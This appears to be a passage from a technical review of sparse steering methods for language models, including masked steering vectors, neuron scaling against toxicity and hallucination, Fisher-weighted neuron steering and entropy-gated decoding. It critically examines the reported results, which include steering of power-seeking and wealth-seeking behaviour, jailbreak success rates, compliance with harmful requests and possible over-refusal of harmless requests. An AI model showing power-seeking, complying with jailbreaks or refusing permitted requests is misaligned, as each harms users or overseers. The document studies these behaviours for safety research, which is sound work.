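The paper concludes that the penalty has little effect, and takes this as a sign that specialised units handle these choices. But for verb number at every word, the penalty removed almost two thirds of the drift while lowering the score by only half a point. Evidently, several interventions can achieve the same goal with very different side effects, and a search that optimises only for the target won't necessarily find the mildest one. DSI doesn't include such a penalty on the 12 tasks.

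The chosen units also varied between runs. In 25 searches for verb number at every word, three units appeared every time, and three others appeared in a third to just over half of the runs. Unit 988, which earlier researchers had identified as a number unit by zeroing units one at a time, was among the three that appeared less often. Several sets can therefore succeed, which is a reason to compare the sets that DSI finds from its ten starting points.

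When the intervention changed only the subject, altering the units had little visible effect on the later activations of the other inspected units, but the verb several words later still changed. The paper suggests that other units store the number and the chosen ones only set it. DSI's neurons may similarly trigger a task that much larger parts of the network carry out.

### Masking a steering vector

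A mask can also thin out an existing steering vector. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, started from BiPO, a method that trains a vector on pairs of answers so that adding it favours one answer and subtracting it favours the other. Their version, CAS-BiPO, learns a mask together with the vector $v$ and changes the hidden state at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v).$$

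The experiments covered four behaviours in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A language model rated the first three from 1 to 4, where higher means more of the behaviour. For the fourth, jailbreaks, the table gives the share that succeeded. All values are for $\alpha = 2$.

| Behaviour | Full vector | Masked vector |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
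| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 0% | 1.7–2.3% |

Doan and colleagues summarise this as keeping 97 to 100 percent of the full vector's effectiveness with 10 to 30 percent of the dimensions. Both figures are too favourable. The first is the masked vector's rating divided by the full vector's, but a model without steering doesn't score zero. On power-seeking, the full vector scored 1.79 at $\alpha = -1$ and 2.16 at $\alpha = 1$. If the unsteered model's score lies between these values, the masked vector kept about 90 to 94 percent of the effect.

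The second figure, 10 to 30 percent, was the target. In the reported measurements, the mask kept between 27 and 45 percent of the dimensions, and changing the target made little difference. For power-seeking, targets of 70, 80 and 90 percent zeros produced masks with 66, 68 and 68 percent zeros. The published loss may explain this, because it multiplies the penalty on the mask by +1 or −1 at random. The penalty therefore shrinks the mask in about half of the training steps and enlarges it in the rest, and the two effects cancel on average.

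Removing dimensions from the vector sometimes made it better at suppressing behaviour. At $\alpha = -2$, the masked vector lowered wealth-seeking to between 1.12 and 1.14, compared with 1.40 for the full vector. It also allowed fewer jailbreaks at $\alpha = 1$ (49 percent, compared with 82 percent), though slightly more at $\alpha = 2$.

Doan and colleagues tried to show that the mask finds the dimensions that cause the behaviour by intervening at layer 15 and measuring activations at layer 16. The dimensions the mask selected, 26.7 percent of the total, contained 94.3 percent of the change. But almost any mask would pass this test, because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the change made at layer 15 carries over to layer 16 in the same dimensions. A more informative test would apply the vector through a random mask of the same size and compare the behaviour.

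| | Learned mask (2021) | DSI | CAS-BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Hidden units of an LSTM | Attention-head neurons | Dimensions of the hidden state |
| Number changed | About 3 to 7 of 1,300 | 1 to 64 of roughly 70,000 to 150,000 for simple tasks | 27 to 45% of 4,096 |
| Operation | Replace the value | Add a constant | Add a constant |
| Side effects measured | Drift at all positions | Fluency and instruction following, on AxBench only | None beyond the four behaviours |

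CAS-BiPO is sparse only compared with a full vector. The paper claims that the method preserves the model's other abilities, but the four behaviours it evaluates can't show that, and the paper itself lists capability checks among the requirements for deployment.

### The case against neurons, and a reply

All three methods assume that a network's existing units are suitable ones to change. Superposition is the main reason to doubt this. Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Zeroing the first neuron erases the first feature. It also shortens the other two vectors to length 0.87 and rotates them, so a later layer that reads along their original directions picks them up at three quarters of their strength. No choice of neurons affects only the first feature, but subtracting its direction would do so when the other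 two are inactive.

Many researchers prefer the features of sparse autoencoders to neurons, partly because earlier comparisons needed far more neurons than features to form a circuit, a small set of units that reproduces a behaviour when all other units stay at their average values. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that those comparisons used the wrong neurons and ranked them poorly.

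They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure $m$ is the difference between the two logits. A circuit $C$ is faithful if it preserves that difference:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with all units of the chosen kind at their averages. If the full model has a difference of 5, the averaged one 1 and the circuit 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked the reverse, that averaging only the circuit's units destroys the preference.

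Earlier work had treated the outputs of the feed-forward block, after the down-projection, as neurons, as Qin and colleagues do. Switching to the intermediate activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with a modified gradient much like the one in DSI, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. With this change, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and sparse autoencoders no longer had an advantage. In two Gemma-2 models, neurons also performed nearly as well as sparse autoencoders.

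The intermediate activations may work better because SiLU acts on each gate coordinate separately, which favors aligning features with individual neurons during training. The hidden state has no comparable coordinate-by-coordinate operation.

Neurons are also more practical because they are already part of the model, while a sparse autoencoder has to be trained first. Using neurons avoids the error that a sparse autoencoder introduces by reproducing the activations only approximately. In the agreement experiments, this error could count as an extra unit of the circuit.

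Arora and colleagues also steered the model with some of the neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned model. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Varying the activation of one neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

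These results are evidence against the claim that behaviours involve too many neurons to trace. They don't address the objection from superposition, which concerns what else each neuron does. The 200 neurons for verb agreement could all take part in dozens of other behaviours, and the circuit would be just as small and faithful. Niu and colleagues' plural neuron in BERT, which also affected "scattered", is a mild example of this overlap. To compare how well neurons, autoencoder features and a dense vector change one behaviour while preserving the rest, researchers could adjust each until it has the same effect on the target, then measure how much the model's behaviour drifts on unrelated text.

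Autoencoder features wouldn't necessarily steer better. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. A feature can be easy to describe and still be a poor choice for intervention, as Guo and colleagues found with observational scores.

The findings also don't carry over directly to DSI, because Arora and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons and DSI changes attention-head neurons. An attention head has no nonlinear function applied to each coordinate of its output. Rotating that output and undoing the rotation in the projection matrix would therefore produce entirely different attention-head neurons without changing the model's answers. Training may still favour some coordinates, since common optimisers adjust each weight separately. Running DSI on randomly rotated heads would test this. If 64 rotated coordinates switched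 on a task just as well, the method's success would come from optimising a few numbers in useful heads, and the individual neurons would have no special meaning.

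## Scaling neurons against toxicity, hallucination and unsafe answers

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang used gradient descent to learn a separate scaling factor for each neuron. Other researchers set such factors without training, using a rule or a formula.

### Weakening toxic neurons by degrees

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) treat every neuron as a detector of toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled Wikipedia comments, through a model and recorded each neuron's highest value in each sentence. To select neurons, they scored each one by its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a neuron that carries no information about toxicity.

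Their method, AURA, multiplies each neuron whose AUROC $A_j$ exceeds 0.5 by

$$\alpha_j = 1 - 2\,(A_j - 0.5) = 2 - 2A_j$$

and leaves the others alone. An AUROC of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.8, and one of 0.85 gives 0.3. The strongest detectors in the tested models had factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

The rule doesn't limit how many neurons it changes. With 2,500 sentences, a neuron unrelated to toxicity would score above 0.5 about half the time by chance, typically by 0.01 or so. It would then be scaled by about 0.98. AURA therefore probably changes a large part of the network, most of it very slightly.

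Graded factors matter because the set of neurons is so large. In MPT-7B, zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to above 1,000, and so did multiplying them all by the best single factor. Smaller sets required a search for a good size. At the best size for each method, zeroing the top neurons reduced toxicity only by a factor of 1.1, while halving their outputs reduced it by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. AURA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34, without any search. Halving the outputs of random neurons made perplexity worse and hardly changed toxicity.

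The next table compares AURA with zeroing the best number of neurons. Toxicity is the share of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence beginnings, for which a classifier labels at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

| Model | Toxicity: unchanged | Zeroed | AURA | Perplexity: unchanged | Zeroed | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% | 18.7% | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
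| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% | 18.0% | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.9% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 10.3% | 17.3% | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

Zeroing did better in the last two models, and in Mistral it also raised perplexity less. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral's feed-forward block has the SwiGLU design, but they don't settle on an explanation. Part of the reason may be where AURA applies its factors. It scales the outputs of all linear layers outside attention, so in a gated block it changes the gate and up projections before the model multiplies them. A neuron with a gate projection of 2 and an up projection of 3 has an activation of 5.3. Halving both projections reduces the activation to 1.1, about a fifth of the original. If the gate projection is −6 instead, halving both makes the neuron's contribution larger, moving the activation from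 −0.04 to −0.21.

Steering lowered average accuracy on five common-sense and knowledge tests by at most 2.4 points among the models in the table, but that average includes a large loss of factual recall. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA fell from 38.2 to 22.7 percent and MPT-7B's from 27.5 to 18.1, while both models improved by about 5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The steered models often answered in full sentences, which TriviaQA's exact-match scoring counts as wrong. After allowing for this, Falcon-7B's loss was still about 9 points, almost a quarter of its original score.

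AURA also reduced toxicity when combined with prompt instructions. In Falcon-7B-instruct, prompts that asked for polite answers reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and by a factor of 2.35 with AURA added. When the prompt asked for toxic language, AURA halved the toxicity on average. It failed on some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, perhaps because the Jigsaw sentences include few examples of that kind.

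### A few neurons that predict hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a much smaller set of neurons, chosen because they indicate when a model is making up an answer. The researchers sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer itself.

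At each token, they measured how much neuron $j$ contributes to the feed-forward block's output:

$$c_j = \frac{\|a_j d_j\|}{\big\|\sum_k a_k d_k\big\|}.$$

They averaged this share over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from all the other cases. Its loss included an L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons.

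The neurons used to detect hallucinations make up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons in six models, or about 35 of 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B. A classifier based on them recognised hallucinated TriviaQA answers with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for one based on the same number of random neurons. It usually also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, though in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than the random-neuron classifier on questions of the second kind.

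Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of all H-neurons by the same factor, from 0 to 3. They measured the effect on "over-compliance", not directly on hallucination. Over-compliance covers accepting a false premise, following a misleading text, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and obeying harmful instructions. Larger factors generally made models more compliant, with average slopes of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, zeroing the neurons lowers compliance by only two or three points on average. The response was also irregular. In Gemma-3-4B, amplification first made the model give in to objections more often and then less often.

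One of the four tests may not measure a fault. It counts a model as over-compliant if the model answers from a text in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training, but users who supply a text often want answers based on it. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is "insufficient for effective control" and that the open problem is to keep the model helpful.

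Instruction tuning changed these neurons less than most others, and they predicted hallucination in the base models too. A search for neurons that training has altered, like Chen and colleagues' search for safety neurons, would probably miss them.

### Many sets predict equally well

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version. Detection still worked with only two to nine neurons, giving AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.97, but the choice of neurons was much less stable. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated with at least one neuron outside the set at above 0.7 in absolute value. When the team resampled the training data, the selected sets overlapped by 45 to 69 percent of their union. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three question collections.

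The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose two neurons make identical contributions on every answer, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2. The penalty is $|2| + |0| = 2$ if one neuron gets all the weight and $|1| + |1| = 2$ if they share it equally, so chance differences in the data decide which neuron stays. A squared penalty would be lower for the equal split, at 2 instead of 4. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with a squared penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among those ranked highest. The classifier can use either neuron for detection, but an intervention that zeroes only one leaves the other active.

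Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2. The team takes the first drop as confirmation of a causal effect because it is statistically significant. But zeroing random neurons caused a drop more than half as large, and the significance test compares the selected neurons with the unchanged model, not with random neurons. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the drop could mean that the model refused more often, which would fit the idea of over-compliance, or that it could recall fewer answers. The team also kept neurons with negative weights, which Gao and colleagues had left out, and their effects may partly cancel those of the neurons with positive weights.

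Changing larger sets of neurons can substantially reduce a model's general accuracy. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) zeroed 68 H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 0.015 percent of the total. The share of untruthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 17.75 to 0.25 percent, but average accuracy on three general tests fell from 73.1 to 55.7. A classifier selects neurons that help predict hallucination, but its weights don't show what else the model uses them for.

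### A benefit and a cost for every neuron

Wu and colleagues' Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering (CANS) estimates, for each feed-forward neuron, how far scaling it would help with the target behaviour and how far the same scaling would disturb the model's output on ordinary text. It then computes a coefficient for each neuron from the two estimates.

The benefit comes from examples that the model itself generated. For safety, the team sampled answers to harmful requests, kept 256 refusals and marked the first refusal phrase in each, such as "not ethical". For toxicity, they collected 500 toxic continuations, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the offensive expression in each. For hallucination, they used 133 truthful answers from Llama and 108 from Qwen, with the words that state the answer marked. For instance, a model replied that bears "do not wear clothing" when asked what they wear when they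 fight in the wild.

Let $\mathcal P$ be the average log-probability of the marked words, with a minus sign if the aim is to suppress them. If $\alpha_j$ multiplies neuron $j$'s activation, the benefit is

$$g_j = \frac{\partial \mathcal P}{\partial \alpha_j}\bigg|_{\alpha=1} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t a_j(t)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal P}{\partial a_j(t)}\Big],$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens of the prompt and answer. This is Leng and Xiong's score with its sign kept and with chosen words in place of a task loss. A positive $g_j$ favours amplifying the neuron, and a negative one favours weakening it. With $\Delta_j = \alpha_j - 1$ as the change in the coefficient, the predicted total benefit is $\sum_j g_j\Delta_j$.

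### Output drift and Fisher information

Wu and colleagues measure how much an intervention changes the model's output by the KL divergence between the unchanged and the scaled model. They compute it over continuations of Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, with the unchanged model writing four continuations of each passage, up to 64 tokens long. Recomputing the divergence for every possible set of coefficients would be impractical, so they approximate it near $\Delta = 0$.

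At that point the divergence is zero. Because it can't be negative, this is its minimum and its slope is zero too, which makes the curvature the first term that matters. Let $s_j$ be the derivative of a continuation's log-probability with respect to $\alpha_j$. The probabilities $p(y)$ of all continuations sum to 1 whatever the coefficients are, so differentiating the sum once and then twice gives

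$$\mathbb E[s_j] = 0, \qquad \mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial\alpha_j\,\partial\alpha_k}\Big] + \mathbb E[s_j s_k] = 0.$$

The curvature of the divergence is the negative of the first expectation in the second equation, and therefore equals $\mathbb E[s_j s_k]$. These values form the Fisher information matrix $\mathcal F$, and the approximation is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \mathcal F_{jk}\,\Delta_j\Delta_k, \qquad \mathcal F_{jk} = \mathbb E[s_j s_k].$$

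This replaces a second derivative with products of first derivatives. One backward pass per continuation computes these first derivatives for all neurons. The squaring has to come before the averaging because $s_j$ averages to zero.

Suppose a model has two equally likely continuations, and amplifying a neuron raises the log-probability of one and lowers that of the other at a rate of 0.4. The Fisher value is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so amplifying the neuron by half ($\Delta = 0.5$) should produce a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.16 \cdot 0.25 = 0.020$ nats. If the gap between the two logits grows in proportion to $\Delta$, the exact value is 0.0199 nats.

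The Fisher matrix for a model with 350,000 neurons has about 120 billion entries. CANS keeps only the diagonal, $F_j = \mathcal F_{jj}$, which gives each neuron a separate penalty and ignores interactions between neurons.

### Spending a fixed budget

The coefficients solve the problem

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_j g_j\Delta_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_j F_j\Delta_j^2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of drift the user will accept. At the best solution, one more unit of drift must buy the same benefit at every neuron, or it would pay to shift some of the budget from one to another. The benefit of a further small change is $g_j$ and its cost is $F_j\Delta_j$, so $\Delta_j$ has to be proportional to $g_j/F_j$. Using up the budget fixes the constant:

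$$\Delta_j = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/F_k}}\;\frac{g_j}{F_j}.$$

For two neurons with $g = (0.4,\ 0.4)$, $F = (0.1,\ 1)$ and a budget of 0.02, the ratios $g_j/F_j$ are 4 and 0.4. The sum under the root is $1.6 + 0.16 = 1.76$ and the root is 0.151, so the changes are about 0.60 and 0.06. The same change to either neuron helps equally, but changing the first disturbs ordinary text a tenth as much, so it gets ten times the adjustment.

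| Use of the budget | Change to first neuron | Change to second neuron | Predicted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.265 |
| Same change to both | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.153 |
| First neuron only | 0.63 | 0 | 0.253 |

CANS gets 74 percent more benefit than equal scaling for the same predicted drift. It gives every neuron a coefficient and limits output drift rather than the number of neurons changed, so by the usual definition it is a dense intervention. Yet leaving the second neuron alone, as in the last row, gives up only 5 percent of the benefit. In the real models, too, most coefficients stay close to 1. Wu and colleagues don't test how many of the small changes they could drop, and keeping only the thousand largest might work almost as well.

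The procedure differs from the formula in two ways. First, it adds a constant to every $F_j$ (damping) so that neurons with a tiny estimated $F_j$ don't get enormous coefficients. The constant is the median of all the $F_j$, so it exceeds the estimated value for half of the neurons. In the example, the median is 0.55, and the first neuron would get only 2.4 times the adjustment of the second.

The other difference is that CANS clips its coefficients, limiting them to between 0.25 and 1.75 for safety and toxicity. This affected at most 0.35 percent of neurons, but in one setting a coefficient was 42 away from 1 before clipping. Clipping can only reduce the predicted drift, but it leaves part of the budget unused, and CANS doesn't redistribute the remainder. In the example, a limit of 0.5 would reduce the first change to 0.50, and the second could then rise from 0.06 to 0.12 within the same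 budget.

Once they have the coefficients, Wu and colleagues fold them into the weights. A scaled neuron adds $\alpha_j a_j d_j$ to the hidden state, which equals $a_j(\alpha_j d_j)$, so multiplying its row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $\alpha_j$ once has the same effect as scaling its activation at every token. The model then runs as fast as before. AURA's scaling factors can also be folded into the weights that produce each scaled output. The drawback of folding is that the change applies to every prompt, harmful or harmless.

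### Results

Wu and colleagues tested each behaviour on Qwen3-4B and one Llama model. They measured how many of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench the model fulfilled, how many of 600 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts led to a toxic continuation, and how many of 400 answers to TruthfulQA questions were untruthful. Capability is the average score on MMLU, BBH (reasoning problems) and IFEval (instruction following). Each cell gives the rate of unwanted behaviour, then capability, both in percent.

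| | Safety, Qwen3-4B | Safety, Llama-3-8B | Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.50 / 74.5 | 14.00 / 68.9 | 19.17 / 74.5 | 37.33 / 36.5 | 32.50 / 74.8 | 17.75 / 73.1 |
| CANS | 1.75 / 73.4 | 1.00 / 65.3 | 1.00 / 75.0 | 16.50 / 37.9 | 29.75 / 74.9 | 0.75 / 73.0 |
| Benefit only, uniform scaling | 1.50 / 71.6 | 1.25 / 60.3 | 4.33 / 72.8 | 17.00 / 36.2 | 30.00 / 74.4 | 3.25 / 68.8 |
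| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 8.00 / 74.1 | 2.75 / 65.1 | 4.50 / 73.9 | 17.83 / 34.6 | 28.75 / 73.5 | 12.00 / 71.5 |
| AURA | 0.00 / 13.9 | 0.00 / 12.3 | 10.83 / 73.0 | 21.50 / 35.2 | 31.00 / 72.4 | 17.00 / 72.5 |
| H-neurons | 16.75 / 74.3 | 8.25 / 63.6 | 16.83 / 75.3 | 32.33 / 34.9 | 28.50 / 74.1 | 0.25 / 55.7 |

CANS reduced the number of harmful requests that Qwen fulfilled from 62 to 7, while lowering its capability by 1.11 points. It nearly eliminated toxic continuations in the same model and untruthful answers in Llama-3.1 without a measurable loss of capability. Making Llama-3 safer lowered its capability by 3.6 points. Hallucination in Qwen hardly changed under any method. AURA's effect on Llama-2 was almost the same as in the original paper, which is a useful check on both teams' results. Outside toxicity, though, AURA eliminated harmful answers only by ruining the model.

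The third row is the closest test of what the cost term adds. It scales the 8,000 neurons with the highest benefit (1,000 for hallucination) by the same amount. CANS is clearly better for toxicity in Qwen and for both Llama-3 models. For safety in Qwen, its advantage depends on the scaling strength chosen for comparison. The table uses the strongest setting, but at the next weaker one, uniform scaling gave 2.25 percent harmful answers and a capability of 73.5, nearly the same as CANS. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cost term, because CANS changes all neurons, in both directions and by different amounts. Setting every $F_j$ to 1 and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged would show what the Fisher values contribute.

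The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The team stopped training as soon as a checkpoint fell below CANS in either capability or rate of unwanted behaviour, and Llama-2's result comes from only three passes over the data. The safety training covered only the first refusal phrase of each answer, which may be too little for an ordinary training loss.

Two methods for safety neurons did poorly on these models. SN-Tune left Qwen's rate at 15.75 percent and lowered Llama-3's to 7.25 percent only after the team quadrupled the learned weight changes, which adds to the doubts about SN-Tune's original results. Patching safety neurons gave rates of 16.50 percent for Qwen and 13.50 percent for Llama-3, but the safer model that supplied the activations was trained on only 256 pairs of answers, far fewer than Chen and colleagues used.

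### Separate prompts, familiar judges

For RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA, Wu and colleagues find and test the coefficients on separate prompts from the same benchmark. The results therefore show that the effect carries over to new prompts of the same kind, but not that it carries over to toxicity or falsehood elsewhere. The safety test is stronger because it uses HarmBench, while the examples for finding the coefficients come from a different collection, although the paper doesn't report checking the two for similar requests.

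The steering strength was chosen using the test data, since the published figure for each method is the lowest rate of harmful answers among the strengths tried on the test prompts. The drop from 62 harmful answers to 7 is too large for this selection to explain, but small differences between methods are unreliable. The selection also means that each method is reported at its most aggressive setting, where capability tends to be lowest. Choosing the strength on a separate set of prompts would have avoided both problems.

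The classifier that picked out toxic continuations for the steering examples also scored the toxicity test, and the same model judged truthfulness in both stages. If either model makes systematic errors, CANS can exploit them to score better. The safety test avoids this problem because its steering examples were chosen by matching refusal phrases, while HarmBench has its own evaluation. However, the test used plain harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the term "attack success" overstates what it measures.

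The hallucination result needs the most caution. Some of the promoted answers in the steering data are "I don't know", and the test measures only whether an answer is truthful, not whether it is informative. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Part of Llama's improvement from 17.75 to 0.75 percent could therefore come from more evasive answers, which a multiple-choice test like MMLU wouldn't detect. Counting the non-answers would show whether this happened.

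### How far the assumptions hold

CANS assumes that its changes are small enough for the two approximations to hold. To test this, Wu and colleagues halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time and compared predictions with measurements. Nearly all predictions of benefit and drift were within 20 percent. This is good evidence that the approximations work for changes of that size to about 2 percent of a model's neurons, but the final intervention changes every neuron, some by more than half. For hallucination, CANS didn't clip the coefficients, so one could become negative and reverse a neuron's effect. In the example with two continuations, a change of 5 would have a predicted drift of 2.0 nats and an exact drift of about 1.3. Such errors don't invalidate the measured results, but they mean that $\epsilon$ controls the strength of the intervention without guaranteeing a limit on drift.

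The assumption of independent neurons is harder to defend. Suppose two neurons each have a Fisher value of 1, and the entry that links them is 0.9. If both coefficients rise by 0.2, the estimated drift is 0.04 using only the diagonal but 0.076 using the full matrix. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the full matrix gives only 0.004. The diagonal therefore underestimates drift when similar neurons move together, and it misses low-drift combinations in which their side effects cancel. Cavus and colleagues' correlations suggest that neurons with near-duplicates are common, at least among those that predict hallucination, although neurons with similar activity may affect the output differently. Wu and colleagues name the missing interactions as a limitation.

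The Fisher values could be reused. In one experiment, the team steered Llama-3.1 against hallucination, then toxicity, then unsafe answers, recomputing the benefits at each stage but keeping the Fisher values from the original model. Capability fell less than it did after fine-tuning on the three goals in turn.

The method uses drift on reference text as a stand-in for capability. When the team doubled the activations of different groups of 8,000 neurons in Llama-3, test scores tended to be lower where drift was higher. Replacing the Wikipedia passages with instructions from a training dataset gave similar results, so the choice of text doesn't seem critical for these three tests. The tests are fairly coarse. Each has about 550 questions, so the average over the three has a sampling error of roughly one point, although comparisons on the same questions are somewhat more precise. The unchanged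 Qwen scored 74.48 in one run and 74.79 in another.

A low average drift can also hide a large change on rare prompts. Continuations of encyclopedia articles seldom contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, so amplifying neurons that begin a refusal causes almost no drift on such text. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the SafeNeuron team measured how often their models refuse these requests. CANS could easily address this by adding the model's normal answers to such requests to the reference text, which would increase the penalty on any neuron whose scaling makes those answers less likely.

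## Correcting hidden states or logits at only some tokens

CANS builds its scaling factors into the weights, so they affect every token of every answer. Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), developed by Hu and colleagues, instead changes the next-token probabilities only at tokens where the model is uncertain.

### The entropy test and the correction

At each step, SIA computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and corrects the distribution if the entropy exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, for example, it would correct probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which have an entropy of 1.08 nats, but not probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, which have an entropy of 0.15 nats.

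For the adjustment, a second network called the value model estimates how good the finished answer will be if it continues with token $y$. With $V(y)$ as this estimate and $\beta$ as the strength, the new probabilities are

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\beta V(y)},$$

which amounts to adding $\beta V(y)$ to each token's logit. If the three tokens have values of −1, 0.5 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, the uncertain distribution becomes 0.10, 0.41 and 0.48, and the third token overtakes the first. Applied to the confident distribution, the same values would give 0.86, 0.08 and 0.07. The first token would remain the clear favourite, so most of the value model's work would be wasted.

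The whole decoding loop has four steps:

1. Run the main model on the text so far and compute the entropy over its full vocabulary.
2. If the entropy is below the threshold, sample the next token from the model's ten likeliest.
3. Otherwise, append each of those ten tokens to the text in turn, have the value model score the ten results, reweight the probabilities and sample from them.
4. Add the chosen token to the text and start again.

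Entropy is only a rough guide to where a correction matters. For small $\beta$, the correction causes a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\beta^2$ times the variance of $V$ under the model's own probabilities. That variance is small when one token has nearly all the probability, in which case entropy is low too. But it is also small when the likely tokens are equally good, even if entropy is high. If the probability is split between "big" and "large", for example, the high entropy will trigger the value model even though the correction will change little.

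The test can also miss a confident mistake. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request, giving "Sure" a probability of 0.97 and "Sorry" 0.02, and the value model scores "Sorry" six points higher than every other token. The correction would raise the probability of "Sorry" to about 0.89, but the entropy is too low to trigger it.

### Training the value model

A reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, normally scores complete answers. SIA needs scores for unfinished ones. Hu and colleagues therefore train the value model so that its average score over all the beginnings of an answer matches the reward $R$ for the whole:

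$$\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(y_{\le t}) - R\Big)^2.$$

A single example doesn't show which token made the answer good or bad. If a two-token answer has a reward of 4, token scores of 4 and 4 fit just as well as 0 and 8. The value model has to learn how to score each token from many answers, and the training set has about 157,000. In the main experiments, the value model is as large as the model it corrects.

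When SIA's value model corrected every token, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on harmful requests from −6.5 to 13.7. ARGS, an older method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers, raised it to −3.5. ARGS also lowered the score on ordinary instructions from 1.8 to −9.6, while SIA's value model raised it to 4.5. The quality of the source of corrections evidently matters a great deal, whichever tokens are corrected.

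### Against correction at every token

Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models for harmlessness (330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI), helpfulness (805 instructions from AlpacaEval) and honesty (817 questions from TruthfulQA). The next table comes from a smaller comparison on 100 prompts per benchmark. Each cell gives the average reward-model score, then GPT-4o's rating from 1 to 10. The first three columns of results are for base models.

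| | Uncorrected | Every token | SIA | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | −10.27 / 3.27 | 12.86 / 8.11 | 12.66 / 8.17 | 7.52 / 5.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmlessness | 3.67 / 6.63 | 15.95 / 9.56 | 15.45 / 9.34 | 17.92 / 8.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | −23.34 / 1.53 | 1.34 / 5.49 | 0.95 / 5.33 | 4.14 / 9.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | 2.55 / 6.66 | 4.16 / 6.89 | 6.20 / 6.97 | 4.20 / 6.95 |
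| Qwen3-4B, helpfulness | 2.39 / 7.17 | 9.70 / 7.18 | 11.07 / 7.69 | 10.06 / 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | −12.50 / 3.99 | 1.54 / 6.09 | 1.37 / 6.25 | 11.06 / 7.37 |

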